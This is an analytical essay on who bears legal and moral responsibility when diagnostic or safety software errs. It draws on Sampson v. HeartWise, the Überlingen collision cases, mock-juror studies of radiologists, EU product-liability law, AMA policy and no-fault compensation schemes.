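The software therefore followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. Sampson's ultrasound measurements came back as "normal". So did his EKG, but Saylor had interpreted that himself. On 18 September a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson and advised him to exercise, lose weight and stop using tobacco. His mother, who was there, testified that he asked whether he was healthy and the nurse practitioner said yes. On 5 October he collapsed at home and died. The autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital thickening of the heart muscle, which had caused a fatal disturbance of his heartbeat.

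His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and the doctors. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial, and she appealed. The Alabama Supreme Court reversed part of that ruling.

| Claim | Supreme Court's decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Upheld the ruling for HeartWise | Interpreting the tests and diagnosing were the doctors' job |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Reversed | A jury could find that its website helped persuade Sampson to go |
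| Negligence by the clinic and doctors | Reversed | They had never asked the trial court to rule on this claim |
| Fraud by the clinic | Upheld the ruling for the clinic | Sampson saw its signs and brochures only after arriving |

Lawyers who write about the case tend to say HeartWise won because of its contract. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* attributes the win to the licence, which left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. That is accurate, but the court gave other reasons too. It accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and having accurate protocols. Alicia Sampson had alleged neither kind of mistake and had no evidence of one. On appeal she argued that the programme was negligently designed, but that claim was not in her complaint and her experts had not made it.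 The court added that her claims were really about medical care. Alabama's malpractice law governs such claims, and both sides agreed that it did not apply to HeartWise.

The court divided responsibility according to who had agreed to do what. The result was similar to the division under the learned-intermediary doctrine, which the court did not mention. The ruling doesn't establish that a software developer owes patients no duty. Another plaintiff could still claim that a protocol was wrong if she alleged it from the start and had an expert to support it.

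The fraud claim against HeartWise survived. Its brochure promised that the assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The court did not decide whether the advertising was false or whether it contributed to the death, because the defendants had not raised those points in the trial court. HeartWise's licence treated the software as an aid to the doctors, but patients read the website, and a developer that makes bolder claims to the public than to doctors weakens its own defence.

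The court let the claim against the doctors continue because the trial court had ruled on a question that nobody had asked it to decide. It did not find that the doctors had been negligent. One justice disagreed with letting the claim continue, because Alicia Sampson had not complained to the trial court about the mistake.

The evidence against the clinic was nonetheless serious. Saylor testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died, according to a footnote reproduced in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*. Stanford HAI summarises the case as one in which physicians followed the software's output, but HeartWise had received only the measurements, and apparently no doctor had looked at the images.

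Joseph Salloum, a cardiologist who testified for the widow, also said the EKG was of such poor quality that he would have repeated it. His main criticism was that the clinic had used the programme on the wrong patient. It was intended for people in their fifties, and several of its tests looked for diseases that almost nobody has at 29. A "normal" result might have been correct for each measurement and still have given very little information about the disease Sampson's family feared.

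### After Überlingen

The 2002 collision over Überlingen led to criminal and civil cases in several countries. The controller on duty never stood trial, because a man who had lost his family in the crash killed him in 2004. Swiss prosecutors charged eight other Skyguide employees with negligent homicide, and in September 2007 the district court in Bülach convicted four and acquitted four.

Three of the four Skyguide employees found guilty over the 2002 collision were managers, who received suspended one-year sentences. The court held that having two controllers on duty could have prevented the collision, and that these managers had tolerated a night shift with only one, according to Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty* (2007). The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* reports that the judge told the defendants none of them could plead that somebody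 else might have prevented the disaster.

The fourth was the project leader for the maintenance work. Press accounts of his sentence differ. Swissinfo reports a fine of 13,500 Swiss francs, The Irish Times reports 150 francs, and DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) adds 90 days in jail. These figures probably describe one penalty, since Swiss courts set fines in daily units and 90 units of 150 francs make 13,500. *The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012), a presentation by two employees of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, reports that nobody appealed.

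Germany also faced a claim, because Skyguide was controlling German airspace. In 2006 a court in Konstanz held the German state responsible for the disaster because Germany had never effectively transferred the task of securing its airspace to Switzerland, DW reported. Germany and the Tupolev's airline settled in 2013, before any final ruling on the legal questions, according to Travel Radar's *Aviation History Uberlingen Mid Air Collision*.

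The families of 30 of the dead also sued Honeywell and ACSS, the American makers of the collision-avoidance equipment. American courts sent the case to Spain, where the Tupolev had been heading. An international convention on product liability required the Spanish judges to apply the law of each maker's home state, New Jersey for Honeywell and Arizona for ACSS. Three courts heard the case, and each reached a different result.

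| | Trial court, 2010 | Appeal court, 2012 | Supreme Court, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's guide was unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System failed to reverse its advisory | Not proved | Yes | Yes |
| Makers should have installed better software | Not proved | Yes | No |
| Others also legally to blame | Control centre 60%, crew 20% | None | Control centre, equally with the makers |
| Damages | $10.5 million | $66.5 million | ACSS's part halved |

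Every court held the pilot's guide against the makers. According to the Spanish Supreme Court's judgment (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia 649/2014*, 2015), the guide had shaped the airline's flight manual and did not state firmly enough that a pilot must follow an advisory over a controller's instruction. The makers replied that the users were aviation professionals, not ordinary consumers, an argument similar to the reasoning behind the learned-intermediary doctrine. The court answered that warnings must also cover mistakes the maker can foresee, including by explaining what to do when the controller and the system disagree.

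The makers also argued that their system had created no danger and was at worst useless. The court rejected this argument, comparing the system to an airbag. If a product is meant to prevent harm and a defect stops it from doing so, the maker can be liable for the harm.

The appeal court found that the conditions for a reversal had been met in theory and that the equipment had still not reversed its advisory, which conflicts with the BFU's view that the condition was never met. The Supreme Court left the appeal court's finding alone because it does not normally re-examine facts. The finding is therefore weak evidence of what happened inside the computers, even though it cost the makers a great deal of money.

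The makers won on the software's design because the Supreme Court held that a company cannot be liable for not installing software that the regulator had not yet authorised. A proposal to fix the reversal logic had existed since 2000, but the FAA approved an improved version only in April 2009. Until then the makers had to follow the approved specification, and two aircraft can coordinate only if their systems use compatible rules.

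The courts blamed the Tupolev's crew less than the BFU had. The appeal court and the Supreme Court both held that the crew was not legally responsible, because the controller had sounded as though he understood the situation and the guide was unclear. The airline still had to compensate the passengers' families under rules that do not depend on fault.

The control centre's share of the blame reduced what ACSS owed but not what Honeywell owed. Arizona law, which applied to ACSS, reduces a defendant's damages to match its share of the fault, even if another party at fault is not in the case, as the parties' experts had described it. New Jersey law, which applied to Honeywell, divides fault only among those the plaintiff has sued, and Skyguide, which ran the control centre, was not a defendant. For every $100 of a family's loss, the court split the amount equally between the two makers and then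 halved ACSS's share, so Honeywell owed $50 and ACSS $25. The families would have had to recover the control centre's $25 elsewhere.

### Why a machine-learned tool would be harder to litigate

An expert can check a result from the HeartWise protocols or TCAS II against their written rules. A learned model has no such rules, and a single missed tumour is poor evidence that the model is defective, because a model with 80% sensitivity in testing is expected to miss about one cancer in five.

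A plaintiff could try to show that the model performed much worse on cases like hers than the maker had claimed. She could also argue that a workable alternative, such as a lower threshold or training data from a wider range of scanners, would have caught the tumour. The maker might reply that a lower threshold would also have sent hundreds more healthy women for tests. The argument would then be about the effects on everyone screened, as it is when a hospital sets the threshold. Few injured people can afford experts to rerun a commercial model on thousands of scans.

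Most claims settle, often confidentially, and a settlement sets no precedent. The lack of decided cases therefore doesn't show that machine-learned tools have harmed nobody.

Engineering has the same gap. Engineers face lawsuits over bad designs and inspections, and a claim could start from a rule that Alicia Sampson relied on against HeartWise. A company that takes on a task under a contract can owe a duty of care to outsiders whom careless work could foreseeably injure. The Alabama court's earlier cases on this rule involved an engineering firm and the water board of the city of Mobile. A consultant who used a learned model to rank bridges for repair and left a dangerous one at the bottom could face such a claim.

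A homeowner whose house was flooded by a burst main would have a weaker claim against the software's maker, because the utility decided which pipes to replace. The homeowner would probably sue the utility, which might reply that it could afford to replace only 1% of its pipes and had chosen them sensibly. American public bodies often have legal immunity for decisions about how to spend limited money. If the utility sued the maker, the outcome would usually depend on their contract, and software licences often limit damages and tell the user to verify the results.

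### What mock jurors decide

With no verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. In a 2021 study, Kevin Tobia and colleagues gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which an AI tool advised a doctor on treatment. The tool recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

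In a study by Tobia and colleagues, participants judged a doctor more favourably for accepting a tool's recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it. When the tool recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection. The researchers concluded that liability law was unlikely to discourage doctors from using such tools and might encourage it. That seems right for tools that recommend what most doctors would do anyway, but the choice is less comfortable for a doctor whose tool recommends something better than standard care.

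In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested the opposite worry, that software could make a radiologist look worse. They had 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and varied what participants learned about the AI. The table shows the share who sided with the patient by saying that the radiologist had not met the duty of care.

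| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and is wrong in 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist rejected a correct AI flag, the share of jurors siding with the patient rose by about 17 points in one case and 13 in the other. An AI that made the same mistake gave the radiologist little or no protection. Telling jurors the AI's error rates helped the radiologist considerably in the brain-bleed case, but in the cancer case the differences were small enough to be chance. Jurors who learned that half the flags were false were more forgiving, presumably because they could see why a sensible person might dismiss one. The share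 of flags that are false is one minus the positive predictive value, and a defence lawyer could call an expert to explain it.

In a further study, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, Bernstein's group varied when the radiologist read the scan. The 282 participants read about a patient whose brain bleed the AI had flagged and the radiologist had dismissed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. The share was lower, at 74 of 140 (52.9%), when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the result.

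A hospital could easily adopt this sequence, but it may protect the radiologist more than the patient, since the experiments by Agarwal and Fogliato gave little evidence that reading first improves the diagnosis. Two readings also take more time than one. Jurors may still be right to see an independent first reading as a sign of care, since many hospitals ask for one.

Mock verdicts can't show how often real patients would win. Participants read a short description without hearing opposing experts or deliberating with other jurors. More than half sided with the patient even when the radiologist had used no AI, whereas American doctors win most malpractice cases that reach a jury. The differences between conditions are more informative than the percentages, but even these might shrink in a trial lasting several days, where the AI would be one detail among many. The studies did not include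 the hospital or the maker as a defendant, so they don't show how a jury would divide the blame.

They can still influence behaviour before any case reaches a court. A radiologist who has read them may follow a flag she believes is wrong, because dismissing it looks worse afterwards than ordering an unnecessary biopsy. Some hospitals may also prefer not to store the software's output where a patient's lawyer could find it, though the EU's AI Act will limit this once its requirement to keep logs takes effect.

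### The European Union's new rules

The EU has changed the law on manufacturers' liability before any court has had to decide such a case. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law that left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive treats software as a product however it is supplied, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

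The injured person must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For a product meant to prevent damage, courts must consider whether it failed in that purpose, much as the Spanish judges did with TCAS II. They must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning after its sale affects its safety. A maker remains responsible for defects in the updates it controls, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

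The directive makes proof easier in several ways:

- If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
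- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can then try to disprove it.

The first change matters more in Europe than in the United States, where parties can already demand many documents from each other before trial. A European patient could ask for a model's test results on people like her. If the model caught 85% of cancers in the maker's trials but only 50% on her hospital's type of scanner, her case would be much stronger than if she could show only that it had missed her own tumour.

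Under the directive, a doctor's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the patient, although the maker may try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. The maker's position is therefore closer to Honeywell's in the Spanish case than to ACSS's. The directive protects only individuals, against injury, death and damage to private property, so a utility could not use it to recover the cost of its own burst main.

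Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The German cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes existing rules that deduct €500 from compensation for material damage and, in Spain, cap a producer's total liability for identical defects at about €63 million. The directive removes both limits. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, though judges must interpret national law in line with it as far as they can. The old law will continue to cover products already on the market, including most of the diagnostic software that European hospitals use today.

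The Commission had proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Governments and the European Parliament did not agree on it, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Claims against doctors, hospitals and engineers therefore still fall under each country's own negligence rules.

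The withdrawal matters less for decision-support tools than for software that acts without human review. According to its introductory text, the proposal did not need to cover harm from a human decision in which AI had only supplied information or advice, because the claimant could trace the harm to a person. A patient whose radiologist read a wrong result and agreed with it would therefore probably have gained nothing from the proposal. It would have mattered more to a patient whose scan the software had cleared without a radiologist looking at it.

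## Does responsibility fall on the people who could have prevented the error?

A court decides who is legally responsible for a wrong conclusion, but that may not be the person who made the mistake or the person who can explain it. After the Überlingen collision, the Tupolev's airline owed the passengers' families compensation whether or not its crew were at fault, and a Swiss court convicted managers who had not been controlling either aircraft.

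"Responsibility" can mean at least three things. *Answering* for a conclusion means giving the reasons for it to someone entitled to ask, such as a patient or a licensing board. *Taking the blame* means facing criticism or punishment for a wrong one could have avoided. *Paying* means compensating the person harmed. Suppose a radiologist reads a mammogram as carefully as her colleagues would, but she and the software both miss a small cancer. She still owes the patient an account of how she read the image, but she doesn't deserve blame. Whether anyone pays depends on the law and the insurance. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that AI creates several separate responsibility gaps, so a remedy for one can leave the others open.

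### Three errors

A ward doctor relies on a sepsis model that raises no alert, and her patient deteriorates. The Tupolev's captain orders a descent and keeps to it after the collision-avoidance system advises a climb. A water engineer decides not to replace a main because a machine-learning model ranked it low risk, and the main bursts.

| | Ward doctor | Tupolev's captain | Water engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
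| Who knew the error rate? | Perhaps nobody, until the hospital tested the model on its own patients | The makers and regulators, from simulated encounters | The engineer, if she tested the ranking on recent breaks |
| Who could have checked the result? | The doctor, by examining the patient | Nobody in the cockpit, in the time available | The engineer, by having a crew inspect the pipe |
| Who chose the tool? | The hospital | European regulators, who required it | The engineer or her utility |

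The engineer had the most control. The doctor could check one patient but could not have worked out the error rate from the few septic patients she sees. The captain knew from his manual that he must not manoeuvre against an advisory, but he could not test whether this one was right.

### When nobody could have foreseen it

Andreas Matthias argued in a 2004 paper, *The responsibility gap*, that nobody can be held responsible for what some machines do. He reasoned that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can predict its behaviour well enough to control it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition by fixing how it works, and the operator meets it by following the manual. But some machines keep learning while in use and change their own rules, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what they will do. Matthias concluded that society must either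 give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

His argument doesn't fit the Tupolev, because engineers wrote the rules of TCAS II by hand, and a proposal to fix the logic for reversing an advisory had existed for two years before the collision. The sepsis model and the pipe ranking did learn their rules, but each version normally stays the same until someone releases a new one. According to *AI liability* in Becker's Hospital Review, the FDA also finalised guidance in August 2025 that lets American makers of AI-enabled devices plan changes, and the tests for them, in advance.

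People can foresee that errors will happen without predicting any particular one. If a hospital sets the updated Epic model to catch 60% of the septic patients it can score, and has 500 such patients a year, it should expect the model to miss about 200 of them. The hospital can't know in advance which 200, but it can keep nurses checking patients who have no alert. If it instead tells staff to take the absence of an alert as reassurance, it can't later excuse a missed case as unpredictable.

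A gap in responsibility can remain when a tool errs on a group too rare for the maker to have tested, as it can when a drug's side effect appears only after a million people have taken it. There may be no one to blame, but the maker can still explain what it tested and pay compensation.

### Responsibility by choice

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, replied in 2015 that machines don't create a responsibility gap by themselves, because people decide how to assign responsibility for them. That year, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of high enough standing accept responsibility beforehand for whatever a military robot did, even if nothing else connected that person to a particular act. In a hospital, that person could be the medical director who approves the sepsis model.

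A medical director can promise to explain a model's errors and have the hospital compensate for them, just as a guarantor can owe a debt that somebody else ran up. That promise doesn't make her guilty of a mistake she could not have prevented, but she deserves blame if she approved the model without asking how often it was wrong.

The reply fits the engineer, who picked her own model, but not the ward doctor, who started work with the alerts already running. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) offers a theory of why buying a tool doesn't move responsibility to the seller, though it is mainly about AI agents and uses worked illustrations, not data. An organisation can treat a capability as a bought-in part when its output is easy to check and responsibility for it can pass to someone else by contract or professional rule. If either condition fails, the organisation has to keep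 the evidence, the review and the sign-off itself. A utility could buy predictions of which service lines contain lead and check them by digging. A hospital that buys sepsis scores has no equally easy check, so it keeps the responsibility.

The theory explains where responsibility tends to stay, which may not be where it should. Within a hospital, it can still fall on the ward doctor. From January 2027, a Californian law will require health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep independent judgement when they use clinical AI tools, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). This should help a doctor who wants to overrule the software, but it will also make it harder for her to say afterwards that she had no choice.

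### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who had limited control over a complex system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

Elish's aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two copilots suddenly had to fly the Airbus A330 by hand, at night and at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

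The French investigators criticised the copilot's handling, but they also found that the crew had not practised flying by hand at that altitude with unreliable airspeed. The stall warning made things worse because it stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the computer to treat as valid and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to set off the alarm. All of this was conventional software. Elish argued that public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors and much less on the automation, which had left them little practice and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

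The copilot did make a fatal mistake, so some of the blame was fair. The idea of a crumple zone is most useful when a person's share of the blame is clearly larger than their share of the control, as with the controller at Überlingen. He was working two screens alone, which his managers tolerated, and a man bereaved by the collision killed him. But the Swiss court blamed those managers, and the Spanish courts found that the Tupolev's crew was not legally responsible, so the people closest to an accident don't always get the blame.

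The ward doctor is at more risk of being blamed for choices she didn't make. The hospital bought the model and set its threshold, but her name is in the patient's record. The water engineer who tested and chose her model is not in a crumple zone if the main bursts, because she controlled the choice she would be blamed for. A junior engineer whose manager hands her a vendor's finished list to seal would be much closer to being in one. She can refuse, although she could lose her job.

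### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, in a debate about autonomous weapons, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for *meaningful human control*. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. *Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Someone who presses a button without understanding what it does therefore has no meaningful control. Neither condition requires a person to operate the system directly, so a designer may have some control even when absent.

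The program that chose patients by predicted cost fails the tracking condition because it responded to spending, while health systems wanted to find the sickest patients. TCAS II also failed it at Überlingen, because both aircraft were descending on converging paths and the software could not reverse either advisory. The tracing condition is easier to meet in that case, since the makers and regulators knew about the weakness. For the sepsis model, the ward doctor can't meet the tracing condition because she doesn't know the error rate, but an official who approved the model after seeing a local test could. The water engineer meets both conditions if she has tested her model and adds the cost of a break to its ranking.

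A hospital could easily satisfy the tracing condition by appointing one official to sign for every tool. Finding one person also doesn't show how to divide responsibility among the maker, the hospital and the doctor. Still, a hospital can apply the condition before it switches a tool on by asking whether anyone there can state how often the tool is wrong for the hospital's own patients and is willing to answer for using it.

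### Judging advice with superhuman accuracy

In a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* brief, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and a colleague argued that medicine already asks doctors for something people can't do. Doctors have to follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, often without knowing how the software reached it, and they carry the blame for both kinds of mistake. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* reports that the researchers call this a "no-win" position and warn that it could lead to burnout and more medical errors.

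Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors against claims, describes the same bind in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026). A doctor who rejects good advice may be accused of negligence, and one who follows bad advice may become the "liability sink".

The brief reports no experiment of its own, but the evidence on radiologists supports much of its argument. Agarwal's participants combined a program's predictions badly with their own readings, and Taib's experienced readers missed cancers they would probably have found unaided. The legal part is somewhat overstated, since negligence law requires reasonable competence, not flawless judgement. But Bernstein's mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who had dismissed a correct flag, and gave little credit to one whose software had made the same mistake, so doctors have some reason to think that hindsight will raise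 the standard.

Myers compares the demand on doctors to expecting pilots to design their own aircraft while flying it. Pilots do answer for aircraft they could not have designed, and they can do so because a regulator has tested the equipment and they have practised handling its failures in a simulator. Patil and colleagues want hospitals to prepare doctors in a similar way, through training and regular feedback on when to trust a tool. A radiology department could, for example, send each radiologist the biopsy results for cases where she and the software disagreed. Patil and colleagues also want lawmakers to clarify who is responsible when a tool contributes to harm.

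### What the AMA proposes

A World Health Organization survey found in 2025 that only four countries in its European region had liability standards for errors by AI systems in health care, Becker's Hospital Review reports. The United States has no national approach to liability for these errors, though the American Medical Association has been trying to shape one.

In October 2026 the AMA published a governance framework for agentic AI, meaning software that carries out clinical tasks with some independence. The framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). On 29 October the AMA published a clinical AI liability framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health organisations. The AMA argues that doctors should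 not have to act as the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when much of the tool's development and use is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a similar principle, that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. Epic's first sepsis model shows why this can favour doctors. Researchers needed the records of tens of thousands of hospitalisations to show how many cases it missed. The maker or a large hospital could have done that, but no ward doctor could. If a technician takes a blurred image and the doctor uses the result anyway, the same principle would put responsibility on the clinic and the doctor.

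The framework also targets indemnification clauses, in which a customer promises to cover the vendor's legal losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). If a court orders a vendor to pay a patient $1 million, the hospital may have to reimburse the vendor. A law that makes vendors liable could therefore change very little unless it also limits these contracts.

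On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates went further and adopted a policy calling for new laws:

- Doctors would have protection from liability if they decline to use an AI tool or to follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.
- When a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor would be liable instead of the doctor.
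- Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they had required the use of a particular product.
- AI companies would have to carry enough liability insurance, and disclose their products' limitations and performance data, as Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*.

The AMA gives the example of software that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. A doctor may have no way to check those inputs, so it makes sense to consider the responsibility of people involved earlier in the process.

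The policy could leave some patients worse off. A program that performs exactly as its label states will still miss some cancers, and a court may not regard those misses as defects. If the law also protects doctors who use the program as intended, and the hospital had left its use optional, some patients whose cancers it missed may have nobody to sue. Today they could sue a doctor who overlooked a tumour that most competent readers would have seen. Lawmakers could keep that claim by protecting only doctors who acted competently, but those doctors already have a defence in negligence law, so they would gain mainly protection from the cost and strain of a lawsuit.

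Legal protection for clinicians who reject an AI tool's advice has a similar difficulty. A radiologist would no longer feel she had to order a biopsy she thinks pointless just because ignoring the tool's flag would look bad in court. But if the protection also covered a doctor who ignored a correct sepsis alert and failed to examine the patient, that patient would be worse off.

Making institutions pay for harm from tools they require would give them a reason to check those tools first. It would also give them a reason to call a tool optional while asking staff to explain every refusal, which would leave doctors under the same pressure with less protection. A hospital that required a tool that prevented forty deaths and contributed to five would pay for the five and receive nothing for the forty. It might then drop the tool, leaving its patients worse off overall.

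The AMA's statements about doctors' authority complicate its case. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the AMA wants AI tools to work at the direction of the treating physician. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports that the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society hold doctors ultimately responsible for decisions. These positions are consistent if the doctor answers for the decision and the maker pays for faults in the software. But the AMA assigns accountability partly by authority and control, so the more doctors insist on directing the tool, the larger their share of the accountability should be.

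### What hospitals and device makers want

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because customers have trouble finding flaws in an opaque tool. Tanner (2026) reports in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* that Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI developers over who will control AI agents and answer for them. Anderson said that the care provider is liable in most American states.

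The hospitals' argument has limits too, because vendors don't set each hospital's alert threshold or decide how many nurses respond to alerts, and they may not see what happened to the patients. The right threshold for the updated sepsis model varied widely between hospitals, and a vendor could monitor that only if the hospitals shared their data.

Testing is also expensive. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, says in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) that some hospitals can afford to evaluate and monitor AI and others can't. If institutions had to pay for every error of a tool they required, a large teaching hospital could test its tools and buy insurance, but a small rural one might not use the tools, and its patients would lose any benefit from them.

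AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approaches for generative AI devices and to avoid post-sale monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. This position concerns regulation, but it also affects compensation, because without data from tools in use, a patient has little hope of showing that a model did worse on people like her than its maker had claimed. AdvaMed has a fair point about low-risk products, since a rule that costs the same for every tool would most burden small makers and tools for rare diseases. Compulsory insurance could have the same effect.

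In England and Wales, a patient currently has to rely mostly on negligence, because courts have held that standalone software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Medical Protection calls this a gap. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges that issues statements on technology and private law, sees an advantage in negligence because it lets a court look at what each party did. According to Phillips, the Law Commission plans to review product liability. Keeping the present law would leave patients to prove who was at fault in a long supply chain. Strict liability would remove that burden but make even careful developers pay.

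### Makers who accept liability

Some makers have accepted responsibility voluntarily. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs taken in ordinary clinics, without a specialist reading them. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the program's errors and carries malpractice insurance. The AMA called for this arrangement in 2019, saying that developers of autonomous clinical systems were in the best position to manage the risk of misdiagnosis.

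The company could do this because its product has one task and a measured error rate. In its main trial, the program's sensitivity was about 87%. At that rate, if 200 of 1,000 patients have disease that needs a specialist, the program will miss about 26 of them, and an insurer can estimate how many of those will lose sight before their next yearly test. The company's promise would not normally cover a clinic that used the program on patients outside its intended use or never told a patient about a positive result.

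Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has also bought malpractice insurance. Anderson told Tanner that Utah was considering shared liability and that more technology companies might come to accept some of it. Under the plan announced in January 2026, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If they find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below about 1.2%, which could still mean up to 1,200 mistakes in 100,000 renewals, some of them harmful. The AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026) cites Doctronic and calls for model laws declaring that AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing.

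Both companies accepted liability for products that act without a doctor reviewing each case. Makers of decision-support tools have less reason to, because they can blame the doctor who signs the conclusion. A maker could therefore keep a hurried human reviewer in the process partly as a legal shield, which would be close to creating Elish's crumple zone on purpose. A well-insured autonomous tool protects patients better than a decision-support tool whose maker has disclaimed all liability. But insurance only provides compensation, so a patient harmed by an insured tool may still have nobody who can explain the decision.

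### Paying without finding fault

Under a no-fault scheme, injured patients can receive compensation without proving that anyone was negligent. In 2021 Søren Holm, Catherine Stanton and Benjamin Bartlett argued that AI strengthens the case for such schemes in health care, because fault and causation are harder to prove when a doctor reaches a decision with an opaque system.

New Zealand has had a general no-fault scheme since 1974. It covers injuries from treatment, and in return patients generally can't sue for compensation. Sweden requires care providers to carry patient insurance, which pays if an experienced specialist would have avoided the injury. Payment still depends on whether someone could have prevented the harm, but the patient doesn't have to accuse anyone. American vaccine makers pay into a national injury fund through a tax on each dose.

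A similar fund for AI tools could charge by use. If a million scans led to 100 payments of $200,000 each, the payments would total $20 million, or $20 a scan. If every maker paid the same $20, makers of accurate tools would subsidise makers of inaccurate ones, and none would have a reason to improve. The fund could instead base the charge on each tool's record, so that a tool with twice the average number of payments per scan cost $40 a scan. But new tools would have no record, and a small maker's charge could rise sharply after two or three unlucky cases.

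Patients whose claims are weak or expensive to pursue would gain most from a no-fault scheme. Those who could have proved negligence would probably lose, because no-fault payments are usually smaller than malpractice awards. Patients whose disease ran its course would still get nothing, however badly they needed help, so the scheme would have to decide whether an earlier alert would have changed the result.

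A patient who receives a payment also may not learn what went wrong. New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner investigates patients' complaints and can find that a doctor or hospital breached a patient's rights. Those powers are designed for care providers, so a patient could get an explanation from the radiologist who accepted a wrong result and still learn nothing from the company that trained the software.
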